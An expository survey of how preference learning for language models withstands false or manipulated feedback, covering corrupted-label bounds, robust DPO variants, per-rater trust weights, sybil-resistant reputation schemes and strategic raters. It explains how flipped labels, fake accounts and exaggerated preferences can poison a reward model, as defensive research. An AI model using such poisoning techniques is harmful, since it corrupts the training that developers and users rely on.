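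The same pattern appears when several agents act together and each has its own preferences. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) add up what each agent could gain by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs. For *n* agents and *m* comparisons, their bound on this sum is of order *n*ε + *n*/√*m* with full coverage, ignoring factors that grow slowly as ε shrinks. If the data cover only one stable outcome and each agent's departures from it, *n*√ε replaces *n*ε. The average per agent therefore does not grow with *n* in either case. Finding a stable outcome is computationally intractable in general, but they give a faster algorithm for a looser notion of stability, and its error floor is also of order √ε.

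All these bounds fall as ε falls, which suggests that a developer can reduce the effect of false comparisons by adding honest ones. But the bounds assume a reward that is linear in known features, so they do not guarantee that this works for a neural network.

### Changing how hard a label pulls

Most methods for language models keep all the data and change the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Several build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. DPO treats an answer's reward as a constant times the logarithm of a ratio: the trained model's probability of giving that answer divided by the starting model's. It then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit these implicit rewards to the comparisons. The same changes to the loss work for an ordinary reward model.

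Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss for random flips at a known rate. If *L* is the ordinary loss for the label as recorded and *L*′ the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

$$\hat{L} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over the flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on honest data. The recorded label is true with probability 1 − ε and false with probability ε, so the terms for the false label cancel and those for the true label add up to (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, which the correction divides out. But each label now has a larger and more variable effect. The loss is 1.125*L* − 0.125*L*′ at 10% flips and 3*L* − 2*L*′ at 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data makes up for this, the same factor as in the calculation above.

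When ε is zero, this loss is the same as ordinary DPO's, so a developer who knows that the labels are clean loses nothing by using it. The risk is assuming the wrong rate. If the developer corrects for a 10% flip rate when no labels were flipped, the loss treats a 73% majority as (0.73 − 0.1)/0.8, or 79%. It treats a 95% majority as 106%, which no finite reward gap can produce, so training keeps widening the gap. More correctly labeled data does not fix this. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the rate by cross-validation.

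R³M, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, does not need a flip rate. It gives every comparison its own outlier term δ, which can explain the label in place of the reward, and charges a penalty λ per unit of δ. If *g* is the reward of the recorded winner minus that of the loser, the best value of the outlier term is

$$\delta = \max\left\{\log\left(\frac{1}{\lambda}-1\right) - g,\ 0\right\}$$

When the model scores the recorded winner far below the loser, δ is large and accounts for most of the disagreement between the model and the label. This limits the label's pull, meaning how strongly it pushes the reward gap during training. In ordinary training the pull is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the label. R³M caps the pull at λ, much as Huber's estimator caps the influence of a distant score.

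Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, argue that a cap is not enough, because a label that is almost certainly false should have no pull at all. Their method, Hölder-DPO, minimises the average of

$$-(1+\gamma)\,p^{\gamma} + \gamma\,p^{1+\gamma}$$

where γ sets how strongly the method discounts unlikely labels. The pull is then γ(1 + γ)*p*^γ(1 − *p*)², which falls to zero as *p* does. S-estimators and MM-estimators ignore distant scores in a similar way. The table compares the methods, with an assumed flip rate of 10% for the corrected loss, λ = 0.5 for R³M and γ = 2, the paper's default, for Hölder-DPO. Only the differences within a row matter, since a developer can rescale each row.

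| Model's probability for the label | 95% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Corrected for 10% flips | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| R³M | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hölder-DPO | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

In ordinary training, the labels to which the reward model assigns the lowest probability change it the most, which helps explain why flipping the clearest comparisons hurt results on HalfCheetah so much.

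Both R³M and Hölder-DPO can distort honest data, because an honest rater who disagrees with the majority looks like a liar. When 73% of honest raters prefer one answer, the true reward gap is 1, but R³M with λ = 0.5 fits a gap of about 1.5. Hölder-DPO distorts the gap more at its default setting. As its row in the table shows, a vote for A and a vote for B always push equally hard in opposite directions, so a 55% majority keeps widening the gap, as a 95% majority does. The model therefore learns which answer most raters prefer but not how strongly. Fujisawa and colleagues list the coarse approximation behind this loss among their method's limitations.

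Hölder-DPO also assumes that the correct reward function would give flipped labels a probability near zero. This is reasonable when one answer is clearly better, but when honest raters split evenly, a flipped label is as probable as a true one, so no loss function can separate them.

### When the number of outliers grows with the data

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error of R³M's reward estimate is at most of order

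$$\frac{s}{n} + \frac{D}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of comparisons, *s* the number of false ones, and *D* the number of separate rewards to learn. The error is of the same order as with honest data if *s* is no larger than *D*, and it vanishes as data accumulate if *s* grows more slowly than *n*. For instance, the number of false labels might grow as √*n*, from 100 in 10,000 comparisons to 1,000 in a million.

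A developer who hires more raters from the same pool should expect the number of false labels to grow in proportion to the dataset. If 1% of labels are false, *s*/*n* stays at 0.01 however large the dataset gets. Since the bound applies to the squared error, the error itself then has a floor of order √ε, as in the results of Mandal and colleagues for weaker coverage.

The theorem also gives no reason to prefer R³M to ordinary training. It sets the penalty at a value equivalent to λ = 1 in the formula for δ, which makes every outlier term zero and R³M identical to ordinary training. The guarantee therefore holds for ordinary training too, and the case for outlier terms depends on experiments.

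### Inverting a consistent liar

The factor (1 − 2ε)² is the same for ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.9, so a rater who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, provided the learner knows which is which. The factor is zero only when ε = 0.5, so only a rater who is wrong half the time provides no information.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, use this in a method called TriTrust-PBRL, or TTP. It learns one reward function for everyone and a trust weight α for each rater, and models the chance that rater *k* prefers A to B as

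$$P_k(\text{A over B}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(r(A) - r(B))\big)$$

A rater who usually agrees with the learned reward gets a positive weight, and one who answers at random gets a weight near zero. A rater who consistently disagrees with the learned reward gets a negative weight, which reverses their answers.

The formula is seriously ambiguous because changing the sign of every reward and every trust weight leaves all the probabilities the same. So no amount of data can show whether three raters are honest and one is lying, or one is honest and three are lying. TTP resolves this in favor of the majority because it starts with equal trust and a reward of zero everywhere, so the first training steps follow the larger group. In simulations, it found the correct direction in all 200 runs with three honest raters and one liar, and the opposite direction in all 200 runs with one honest rater and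 three liars. When the initial rewards were large and random instead of zero, it found the correct direction in only 36% of runs with three honest raters and one liar.

TTP requires a record of who gave each label and enough labels from each rater to learn the sign of that rater's weight, so it can't learn the weight of a liar who uses a new account for every answer. It also assumes that raters lie consistently. In the simulations, a rater who lied on a random quarter of comparisons ended with a slightly positive weight, so someone who lies about only one topic might keep some influence there. Pooling everyone's labels doesn't solve these problems either. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* that, in online learning from several imperfect sources, treating all labels as honest can multiply the regret due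 to bad feedback by √*K* over *K* rounds.

Hosseini and colleagues also warn that inverting a rater's answers makes sense only if all raters share a goal. If a minority sincerely wants the opposite of what the majority wants, TTP treats that minority's votes as support for the majority.

### The premium on honest comparisons

The experiments usually measure well how much a method protects against false comparisons, but they give a poor measure of how much learning efficiency it loses. The table gives one main result for each method. Film review scores run from 0 to 1, HalfCheetah scores are shares of the return from training on the true reward, and dialogue scores are how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

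| Method and task | False labels | Ordinary method | Robust method | Honest labels, ordinary and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected DPO, positive film reviews | 40%, at random | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99, and the same by design if ε = 0 |
| R³M, HalfCheetah | 25%, on the clearest pairs | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.96 and 0.97 |
| Hölder-DPO, multilingual dialogue | 40%, at random | 60% | 65% | No comparison for this task |
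| TTP, robot arm sweeping an object into a hole | One rater in four always wrong | Near 0 | About 85% | No comparison for this task |

The HalfCheetah figures come closest to directly measuring how much performance R³M loses when labels are honest. In one condition, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the standard description of an honest rater, though Bukharin and colleagues did not label it as a test on clean data. R³M lost nothing there, but with ten runs of each method and standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.08, the test could have missed a loss of several points. The researchers also picked their settings by the true return of the resulting policy, which a developer who needs a reward model would not know. When 6.25% of the clearest labels were flipped, ordinary training did slightly better than R³M, scoring 0.94 against 0.90.

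The film-review results for corrected DPO lack the useful control, which would combine honest labels with a wrongly assumed flip rate. The 40% result is also a weaker test than it seems. By the flip-rate calculation, 10,000 labels with 40% flips carry at most as much information as 400 honest ones, yet the model scored as well as one trained on 10,000 honest labels. A few hundred honest labels would probably have been enough for this task, so a method could waste most of its data without lowering its score. The correction did less well when Chowdhury and colleagues trained a separate reward model, raising the score from 0.78 to 0.94, compared with 0.99 for honest labels. In Fujisawa and colleagues' dialogue experiments, also with 40% flips, corrected DPO did slightly worse than ordinary DPO on both models tested.

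In another dialogue experiment, Fujisawa and colleagues included a condition without added flips, and they report that Hölder-DPO did best throughout. However, when they used Hölder-DPO to find and remove suspect labels in Anthropic's dialogue dataset and then trained again, ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data. They conclude that simpler methods can work better once the labels are clean.

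TTP's experiments came close to measuring how much extra data resistance to manipulation requires. In a simulated walking task, Hosseini and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 500 to 5,000 and included a group of five honest raters. But they ran only TTP there, so the results don't show how many comparisons the ordinary method would have needed. The same experiment supports the idea that liars are useful. With two honest raters and 500 comparisons, the walker scored 263 when the other three raters answered at random, and 533 when one of those three always lied instead.

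The missing control can't be run on real datasets, because nobody knows which of their labels are honest. With no added flips, R³M's win rate was about four points higher than ordinary DPO's on both Anthropic's dialogue data and a set of summaries. Each win rate comes from 800 prompts and has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Bukharin and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the datasets contain false labels, and R³M marked 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons as outliers. Hölder-DPO estimated that about 25% of the dialogue data was contaminated. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors disagreed with one another at close to that rate, so many of the suspect labels may be honest disagreement. Fujisawa and colleagues read the examples that their method had removed and found that many were harmful requests that a chatbot should refuse, where both answers had given the information and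 raters had no good option.

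## Learning without knowing which raters are honest

Most of the defences described so far need honest feedback to outnumber false feedback, but an attacker who can open accounts freely can make false feedback the majority. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, an open system that gives AI agents public reputation scores. The researchers looked for groups of reviewing accounts with a shared source of funds, removed the feedback that seemed to come from fake identities, and recomputed the scores. The main effect was to leave many agents with no feedback and therefore no score. The system's one defence did little, because an operator could fund a new wallet and send feedback through it.

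*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) found a similar limit when hospitals jointly train a model by sending updates based on their own records. Three defences that judge updates by their content all failed when 50% or 60% of the participants were fake.

A learner that keeps a record for each account has more evidence to use, because an attacker with a thousand accounts has to earn trust separately for each one.

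### Influence that raters have to earn

The Influence Limiter of Resnick and Sami protects one target user, or a group of users who all receive the same recommendations. It keeps a balance for every rater:

1. When a rater scores an item, the system notes how much the score changes its prediction of what the target will think.
2. When the target later rates the same item, the system checks whether that change made the prediction more accurate or less. The rater's balance rises or falls by the difference.
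3. On the next item, the system scales down the rater's influence until the worst harm it could do is no larger than the balance.

Each new account starts with a small allowance, *c*/*n*, so

$$\text{largest possible harm on the next item} \;\le\; \frac{c}{n} + \text{total past contribution}$$

An attacker can build up a balance with accurate ratings and then use it on false ones, but the net harm never exceeds *c*/*n* from one account, or *c* from *n* accounts. Resnick and Sami call a system (*n*, *c*)-robust if an attacker with at most *n* fake identities cannot cause more than *c* of immediate damage, summed over all items. The guarantee holds whatever share of the raters is honest, because the system scores raters against the target's own ratings. This also gives raters a reason to be accurate, since accurate ratings increase their influence.

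Honest newcomers lose influence too. Suppose that one rating at full influence can do at most 1 unit of harm, that *c* is 1, and that the system guards against 1,000 fake identities. A new account then starts with a balance of 0.001, which gives it a thousandth of full influence. If an honest rater's scores improve the predictions by an average of 10% of the amount at risk, then, ignoring luck, the balance grows by 10% with each rating and reaches 1 after 73 ratings. Over those 73 ratings, the system uses about ten ratings' worth of the rater's information and loses about 62.

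The loss depends only on the logarithm of *n*/*c* because the rater's balance compounds. With a thousand times as many fake identities, the rater starts with a balance a thousand times smaller but makes up the difference in another 72 ratings. A rater whose scores are half as informative needs 142 ratings to reach full influence, but each rating carries half as much information, so the total loss is about the same. The table gives the share of an honest rater's information that the system loses in this example.

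| Fake identities guarded against | Rater with 100 ratings | Rater with 1,000 | Rater with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 1 million | over 99% | 13% | 1.3% |
| 1 billion | nearly all | 21% | 2.1% |

The loss works like an entry charge, and it falls mostly on people who rate a few items and leave.

### Why newcomers look like guessers

The Influence Limiter discards at most on the order of log(*n*/*c*) units of information from each honest rater, which is also the worst-case minimum for every (*n*, *c*)-robust method. To prove the minimum, Resnick and Sami consider attackers who guess. Among 1,000 accounts that answer yes or no at random, about one will get its first ten answers right, and among a million, about one will get its first 20 right. A system that gives raters full influence after ten correct answers will therefore give it to some guessers, whose later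 answers add errors. To keep the damage below *c*, the system has to wait until even the luckiest of *n* guessers would probably have made mistakes. An informed newcomer has to wait just as long, because nothing yet distinguishes it from a lucky guesser.

In this example, each doubling of the number of fake accounts means an honest rater must give about one more answer before being trusted. If the supply of accounts is unlimited, no record is long enough to earn trust. A developer can therefore reduce the loss by making accounts expensive or hard to open, although cutting the number of fake accounts tenfold saves each honest rater only a fixed number of answers.

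The upper and lower bounds differ by a constant factor, so a somewhat better method may exist. A larger gap in the guarantee is that it covers a rating's immediate effect on the current prediction but not its effect on later ones. An attacker who knows how the system combines ratings can send one that does no harm now but distorts later predictions for other items. Resnick and Sami considered this a more serious threat in recommender systems than in prediction markets, because the algorithms are well known and easy to anticipate. Reward models would be at least as exposed, since each label changes the predicted reward of many other answers.

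### Regret for an unknown honest group

The learner in Christiano's dissertation protects many users at once and has no target whose ratings it can take as true. In each round, the learner makes a decision for one user, whose account it knows, and the user reports a loss between −1 and 1. Regret, as before, counts only the honest users' losses. In the basic version, the learner also finds out how every other strategy would have done for that user.

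An ordinary learner gives more weight to strategies that do well. Manipulative users can exploit this by reporting that a good strategy failed them. Christiano's learner therefore gives every strategy its own filter, which sets how much the strategy counts in decisions for each user. The filter starts by including every user fully and adjusts to make the strategy's weight grow as fast as possible. If 100 accounts keep reporting that a good strategy fails, its filter comes to exclude those accounts, and the strategy keeps its weight for the other users. If the learner did much worse than this strategy on honest users' decisions, the strategy's weight would grow until the learner followed it.

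Apart from constants, the regret of the honest group is at most

$$\eta T + \frac{M + \log S}{\eta}$$

where *T* is the total number of decisions, *M* the number of users outside the group, *S* the number of strategies, and η the learning rate, which sets how strongly the learner reacts to each report. Suppose there are *N* users with *k* decisions each, and a share α of them is manipulative. Then *T* is *Nk* and *M* is α*N*. With many users, log *S* is negligible by comparison, and the best choice of η makes the two remaining terms equal. Their sum is of order √(*TM*), or *N*√(*k*α). This gives

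$$\text{extra regret per user} \approx \sqrt{k\alpha}, \qquad \text{extra regret per decision} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{k}}$$

If 10% of users are manipulative, the extra regret is about 0.32 per decision when each user makes one decision, and 0.03 when each makes 100. If 1% are manipulative, the figures are 0.1 and 0.01. A service is therefore much better protected when its users return regularly than when they come only once.

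The extra regret per decision for Christiano's learner shrinks to zero even if the share of manipulative users stays at 10%. By contrast, a permanent error remains when the corruption budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Christiano's learner avoids that error because each report is linked to an account, so it can discount all of an account's reports together. Its extra regret therefore depends on how many users are manipulative, not on how much false data each one sends.

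The learner still does worse than an ordinary one when everyone is honest, because the developer has to choose η without knowing how many manipulators there are. If the developer prepares for 10% manipulators and there are none, the second term almost vanishes but the first remains, so the guarantee improves only by about half. A developer who correctly expects no manipulation can choose a smaller η and do as well as an ordinary learner.

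### What friendships add

The learner can do better if it has data on which users are friends, because creating fake accounts is easier than persuading honest people to befriend them. Christiano's bound for this case uses the share of honest users' friends who are manipulative, instead of the share of all users who are. If 10% of users are manipulative but only 0.1% of honest users' friends are, the extra regret per decision falls from about 0.32 to 0.03, even if each user makes only one decision.

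The full theorem gives a weaker guarantee, because it adds (log *m*)/*m* to the share of manipulative friends, where *m* is the number of friends each user has. The extra regret for a single decision is then about 0.22 with 100 friends per user and 0.09 with 1,000, again leaving out constants. Christiano knew of no statistical reason why the added term could not be as small as 1/*m*, which would lower the figure for 100 friends to about 0.1.

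### When users see only one answer

Chatbot users usually see one answer and can't report whether they would have liked the others. Christiano proved that this can remove nearly all the benefit of pooling feedback. Suppose there are 100 unrelated styles of answer and each user makes 50 decisions. Each user can try at most half of the styles, so there is at least one style that half of the users never try. If each user would have liked each style with a probability of one half, about a quarter of all users never try this style but would have liked it. That quarter could be the honest group, whose members could have had no losses with this style, but in Christiano's construction the learner's losses grow in proportion to the number of decisions.

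The learner can't rule this out by asking other users about the style, because any of them might be lying. With 100 styles in the worst case, robust pooling is hardly better than letting each user find a good style alone. This limitation matters much less when there are only a few actions, such as answering or refusing. Earlier work obtained stronger guarantees by assuming that all honest users expect the same loss from the same option, so the difficulty comes from allowing honest users to differ.

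### Disagreement that looks like an attack

Honest users differ, and a learner that judges feedback by its content can mistake them for attackers, as the filter algorithm did with some of the genetic data. Looking for suspicious agreement can also fail. In the hospital experiment, *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* tested a defence that ignores participants whose updates are too alike. It worked perfectly against identical fakes, even when they made up 60% of participants. But when each fake added its own random noise, the fakes became less alike than the honest hospitals, whose updates shared real medical patterns, so the defence ignored the honest hospitals instead.

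*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that large models cannot be both highly accurate and secure, mainly because honest users disagree. The argument rests on several premises, each open to question.

They first claim that large models depend on data from unverified users. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, and all the books ever written have perhaps 10 trillion. In ten years, a billion people who each type a page a day would produce a hundred times as much as all those books. Some of these users are fake. Facebook removed 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. The premise is strong for the text that a language model first learns from, but weaker for value learning, which needs far less data. Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 contractors, and a developer can check 40 identities. The premise is also strong when a developer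 trains on ratings from the public, as OpenAI did before the sycophancy episode.

The next premise is that accurate models must be very large because they have to memorise so much. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite the steady gains from scaling and an estimate that human-level conversation might need 10 trillion parameters. Smaller models can also satisfy users, though, since raters preferred Ouyang and colleagues' small fine-tuned model to the far larger GPT-3. Even with a billion parameters, the rest of the argument applies in a weaker form.

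El-Mhamdi and colleagues then observe that users want different things from a model. Asked to complete a sentence about the greatest tennis player of all time, some will write Roger Federer and others Serena Williams, and collecting more data from each of them will not remove the disagreement. They concede that if all honest users drew their data from the same distribution and each supplied enough of it, an honest majority would be sufficient for secure learning.

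Secure learning is linked to robust statistics because training repeatedly averages vectors from different users, each describing how that user's data would change the model. A method that could learn securely from any data would therefore have to estimate a mean securely, which is impossible beyond a certain accuracy. This rules out a method that is secure for every learning problem, but it does not prove that training a language model is one of the hard cases. El-Mhamdi and colleagues claim only that it is unlikely to be easier.

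The impossibility result itself has a short proof. Suppose that 100 raters score an answer from 0 to 100, that ten of them are malicious, and that 90 give it 0 while ten give it 100. If the ten high scores are the malicious ones, the honest mean is 0. But if the high scores are honest and the malicious raters are among those who gave 0, the honest mean is 1,000/90, or about 11. The data are the same in both cases, so any estimate is wrong by at least 5.6 points in one of them. In general, with *f* malicious users out of *N* and vectors at most a distance Δ from the centre, no method can guarantee an error below

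$$\frac{f}{N-f}\,\Delta$$

This error floor is higher than the 1.4 points for scores on a bell curve, because here the learner has no information about how honest opinions are distributed. The ten high scores might come from an attacker or from a minority with unusual needs, so a method that discards them to stop an attacker would also ignore such a minority.

Finally, El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that Δ grows as the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, Δ is then a million. If one user in a thousand is malicious, the unavoidable error is about 1,000. The error reaches this figure only if all the honest disagreement lies along a single line, as in the example with scores of 0 and 100, with a standard deviation of about 63,000 along that line. If the same amount of disagreement were spread evenly over a trillion directions, the standard deviation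 in each would be 1.

The difference matters because Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, proved an error bound that depends on the standard deviation in the most variable direction, not on the number of directions. With an even spread, the known rate of σ√ε for distributions of limited spread gives an error of about 0.03 instead of 1,000. But their bound also requires more users than parameters, and no service has a trillion users, so neither result settles the matter for the largest models. The impossibility argument is more convincing where honest opinions divide along a few lines, as they often do in politics, than where people differ in many unrelated ways.

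El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider their own threat model too optimistic, because authentic users also spread hate speech and misinformation, sometimes under the influence of organised campaigns. Among other remedies, they propose certifying the people who provide data, ideally by giving every person a single verifiable digital identity. That would limit fake accounts, but the ten dissenting raters in the example could all have valid identities.

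### A guarantee for every group

The example with 100 raters has no good solution because the learner must produce one number for everybody. Christiano's learner makes a separate decision for each user, so it doesn't have to determine which group is honest. It can give both the 90 raters and the ten what they like, and whichever of them are honest will do well. Its guarantee holds simultaneously for every possible group of users, with each group's results compared to the best strategy for that group. Christiano noted in an earlier paper, *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, that groups with incompatible tastes can coexist under such a guarantee.

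Small groups pay more for it. One version of the algorithm starts with a fixed probability that each user belongs to the group. If that probability equals the group's true share *h*, the extra regret per decision for its members is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\left(\log\frac{1}{h} + \frac{1-h}{h}\log\frac{1}{1-h}\right)}$$

The table leaves out constants and the ordinary added loss from choosing among strategies. Losses lie between −1 and 1, so a figure of 2 or more gives no guarantee.

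| Group's share of users | 1 decision each | 100 decisions each | 10,000 decisions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| 0.1% | 2.8 | 0.28 | 0.028 |

A group with 10% of the users needs about nine times as many decisions per member as a group with 90% to reach the same accuracy. The developer can choose only one starting probability, so groups of other sizes get weaker guarantees than the table gives. Still, a minority that uses the service often enough gets nearly the same treatment as if its members had known one another and pooled their data.

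The last row also describes a system with 999 fake accounts for each honest user. As with the Influence Limiter, the number of decisions needed grows without limit, with the logarithm of the number of fakes. Christiano suggests charging each account an entry fee and sharing the proceeds so that extra malicious accounts don't harm honest users, but leaves the design of such a scheme as an open problem.

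Separate decisions are not always possible or desirable. A chatbot can write short answers for one group and long ones for another, but a developer may want a single rule for requests about weapons. The guarantee also covers only what happens to the group's own members, so it does not protect people harmed by what another group wants.

### Several answers instead of one

When most of the data may be false, a learner that needs one answer can first narrow the possibilities. List-decodable learning aims to produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is nearly right. Suppose that 30% of raters are honest and their scores follow a bell curve centred on 60, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The liars could form two more groups of the same size and spread, one centred on 20 and the other on 90. No method can identify the genuine group, but the learner can list all three centres.

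Charikar and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for this in high dimensions. If a share *h* of the data is honest, with a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the algorithm returns on the order of 1/*h* candidates. At least one of them is within a distance of order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/h)}{h}}$$

of the true mean. The list can be short because false data have only two options. If they resemble the honest data, they can't move the answer far, and if they don't, the algorithm can separate them into a different cluster. At most 1/*h* separate clusters can each contain a share *h* of the data.

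For *h* = 10%, the distance is about 5.5σ times a constant. That is too large to be useful for a single score out of 100 with a σ of 10 points. It is more useful when raters score 10,000 qualities at once, because a typical honest rater is then 100σ from the mean. If at least 51% of the data are honest, the algorithm needs to return only one candidate.

A list also includes a separate candidate for an honest minority that makes up a share *h* of the raters, whereas a filter would discard that minority as an outlier. Someone then has to choose openly among the candidates.

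### How much trusted data is enough

The developer can make that choice with a small set of trusted ratings. In the example with centres at 20, 60 and 90, asking one trusted rater for a score and picking the nearest centre would be right about 91% of the time. Averaging three trusted scores would raise that to 99.5%.

The chance of mistaking any given wrong candidate for the right one falls exponentially with the number of trusted ratings. Charikar and colleagues therefore expect on the order of log *m* trusted ratings to be enough to choose among *m* candidates. For instance, if every wrong candidate is one standard deviation from the right one, about 26 trusted ratings are enough to choose among ten with 95% confidence, and about 61 to choose among 1,000. In some prediction problems, Charikar and colleagues need only one trusted example, because the untrusted data have already ruled out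 most possible answers.

The chosen candidate can't be more accurate than the list. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, asked how much longer the list has to be for one candidate to come within δ standard deviations of the truth. For honest data on a bell curve with the same known spread in every direction, the necessary and sufficient length is

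$$L = \exp\!\left(\Theta\!\left(\frac{\log^2(1/h)}{\delta^2}\right)\right)$$

where Θ means "up to constant factors". The number of dimensions does not appear. Choosing from this list takes on the order of (log *L*)/δ² trusted ratings. With 10% honest data and a target of half a standard deviation, this is about 85, leaving out constants. With 10,000 qualities to estimate, the developer would need about 40,000 trusted ratings if there were no untrusted data at all.

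Reducing the number of trusted ratings requires an enormous number of untrusted ones. The list in this example has more than a billion candidates, and the theorem requires a number of untrusted ratings that is exponential in the length of the list. The result shows what can be learned from the data, but it is practical only when a larger share of the raters is honest or the target is less ambitious.

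Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, studied a problem closer to everyday data collection. A developer wants to find the best items in a large collection, such as the best tenth of a set of chatbot answers. Only a share *h* of the raters is reliable, and the rest may collude, knowing exactly how the reliable ones behave. If *h* is below one half, the developer also needs some ratings known to be trustworthy, because the unreliable raters could apply the reliable raters' pattern of ratings to a shuffled list of items, and both groups would look equally consistent.

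Their method works in three steps:

1. Each rater scores a random selection of items. Two raters will rarely have scored the same ones, so the algorithm fills in the missing scores by looking for a simple pattern that many raters share.
2. Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best, so they form a cluster containing at least a share *h* of all raters.
3. The developer scores a few random items after everyone else has finished, so that the liars can't adapt to those scores, and keeps the raters who agree with them best.

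Let β be the share of items the developer wants, and δ the permitted loss in their average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. Apart from constants and logarithms in the first expression, the numbers of ratings that suffice are

$$\text{per rater: } \frac{1}{\beta h^3\delta^4}, \qquad \text{by the developer: } \frac{\log(1/h\beta\delta)}{\beta\delta^2}$$

Neither number grows with the size of the collection if there are as many raters as items. The developer's share is close to the minimum when *h* is no larger than β, but Steinhardt and colleagues think the number per rater could probably be lower.

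Suppose the developer wants the best quarter of the items and accepts a quality loss of 0.2. If 40% of the raters are reliable, the formulas give about 390 ratings for the developer and 39,000 for each rater. If 20% are reliable, the developer's number rises only to about 460, but each rater's rises to more than 300,000.

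## Raters who lie to get their way

Discarding every rater who exaggerates would exclude people with a real stake in the outcome, so a developer may prefer a learning rule under which raters gain nothing by lying.

Suppose three raters tell a developer how long a chatbot's answers should be, and their ideal lengths are 100, 200 and 400 words. If the raters are honest and the developer averages their reports, answers will be 233 words long. The rater who wants 400 can claim to want 900, which raises the average to 400. The others can exaggerate too. If the form accepts any number from 0 to 1,000, the reports settle at 0, 0 and 1,000, because no rater can then do better by changing their own report. Answers end up 333 words long, a figure that depends on the form's limits.

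The median of the honest reports is 200 words. The rater who wants 400 gains nothing by claiming 900, since the median stays at 200, and claiming less than 200 would make answers shorter. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the rater who wants 100. Moulin showed in 1980 that the median is strategyproof when each rater has one ideal value and likes results less the further they are from it. But the median does not depend on how far away the outer raters are. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, total dissatisfaction is about 7% higher at 200 words than at the mean of 233. The median also needs more data than the mean.

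In general, a rule is strategyproof if, for every rater *i*, every possible lie and every set of reports from the others,

$$J_i(\text{truth},\ \text{others}) \ \ge\ J_i(\text{lie},\ \text{others})$$

where *J*ᵢ is the true value to rater *i* of the policy that results. A rule is approximately strategyproof if no lie gains more than some small amount. Kleine Buening and colleagues use both definitions, with expected values because labels are noisy. In their model, a liar picks a false reward function and answers every comparison as if it were true.

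Raters can exaggerate a preference even when they only compare options, by choosing the same one too consistently. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who values A only 0.2 more than B should pick A about 55% of the time. If the rater picks A 95% of the time instead, the gap appears to be about 3.

### What one liar can do

Suppose one rater values only humour and another values only detail. Answer A gives each rater 0.5 points. Answer B gives the first rater 0.75 points and the second 0. A learner that maximises the total picks A. But the rater who likes humour can pretend to dislike detail as strongly as they like humour. With this false report, A scores 0.5 in total and B scores 0.75, so the learner picks B and the liar gains 0.25 points. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie can also defeat a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off rater.

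The damage can be much greater. Suppose that ten raters each gain 1 point from A and nothing from B, while an eleventh gains 0.01 from B and nothing from A. B also contains many emoji, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh rater pretends to love emoji enough to appear to value B at slightly more than 10 points, the learner picks B, and the raters' total gain falls from 10 points to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that one strategic rater can destroy almost all the achievable reward, even if the learner has unlimited data.

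The construction works only because the ten honest raters have mild preferences compared with the strongest preference the learner can infer. A tighter limit on inferred strength would reduce the damage, but it would also make the learner underestimate preferences that really are strong.

### Why strategyproof rules can do badly

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, concerns deterministic voting rules that can elect any of at least three candidates. If no voter can ever gain by lying, whatever the voters' preferences, then one voter is a dictator whose favourite always wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the theorem to learning from feedback:

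1. Take an election with *k* voters and turn each candidate into an answer with a feature of its own. Each rater gets a reward of 1 from their favourite answer, slightly less than 1 from their second choice, and almost nothing from the rest.
2. Run the learner on this problem and elect the candidate whose answer it picks. If the learner is strategyproof, so is this voting rule.
3. By the theorem, the rule either has a dictator or never elects more than two of the candidates.
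4. If there is a dictator, let everyone else rank the dictator's favourite last and the dictator's second choice first. The learner then picks an answer worth about 1 point in total, although another is worth almost *k*. If the rule elects only two candidates, let all the raters prefer other answers, and the total is close to zero.

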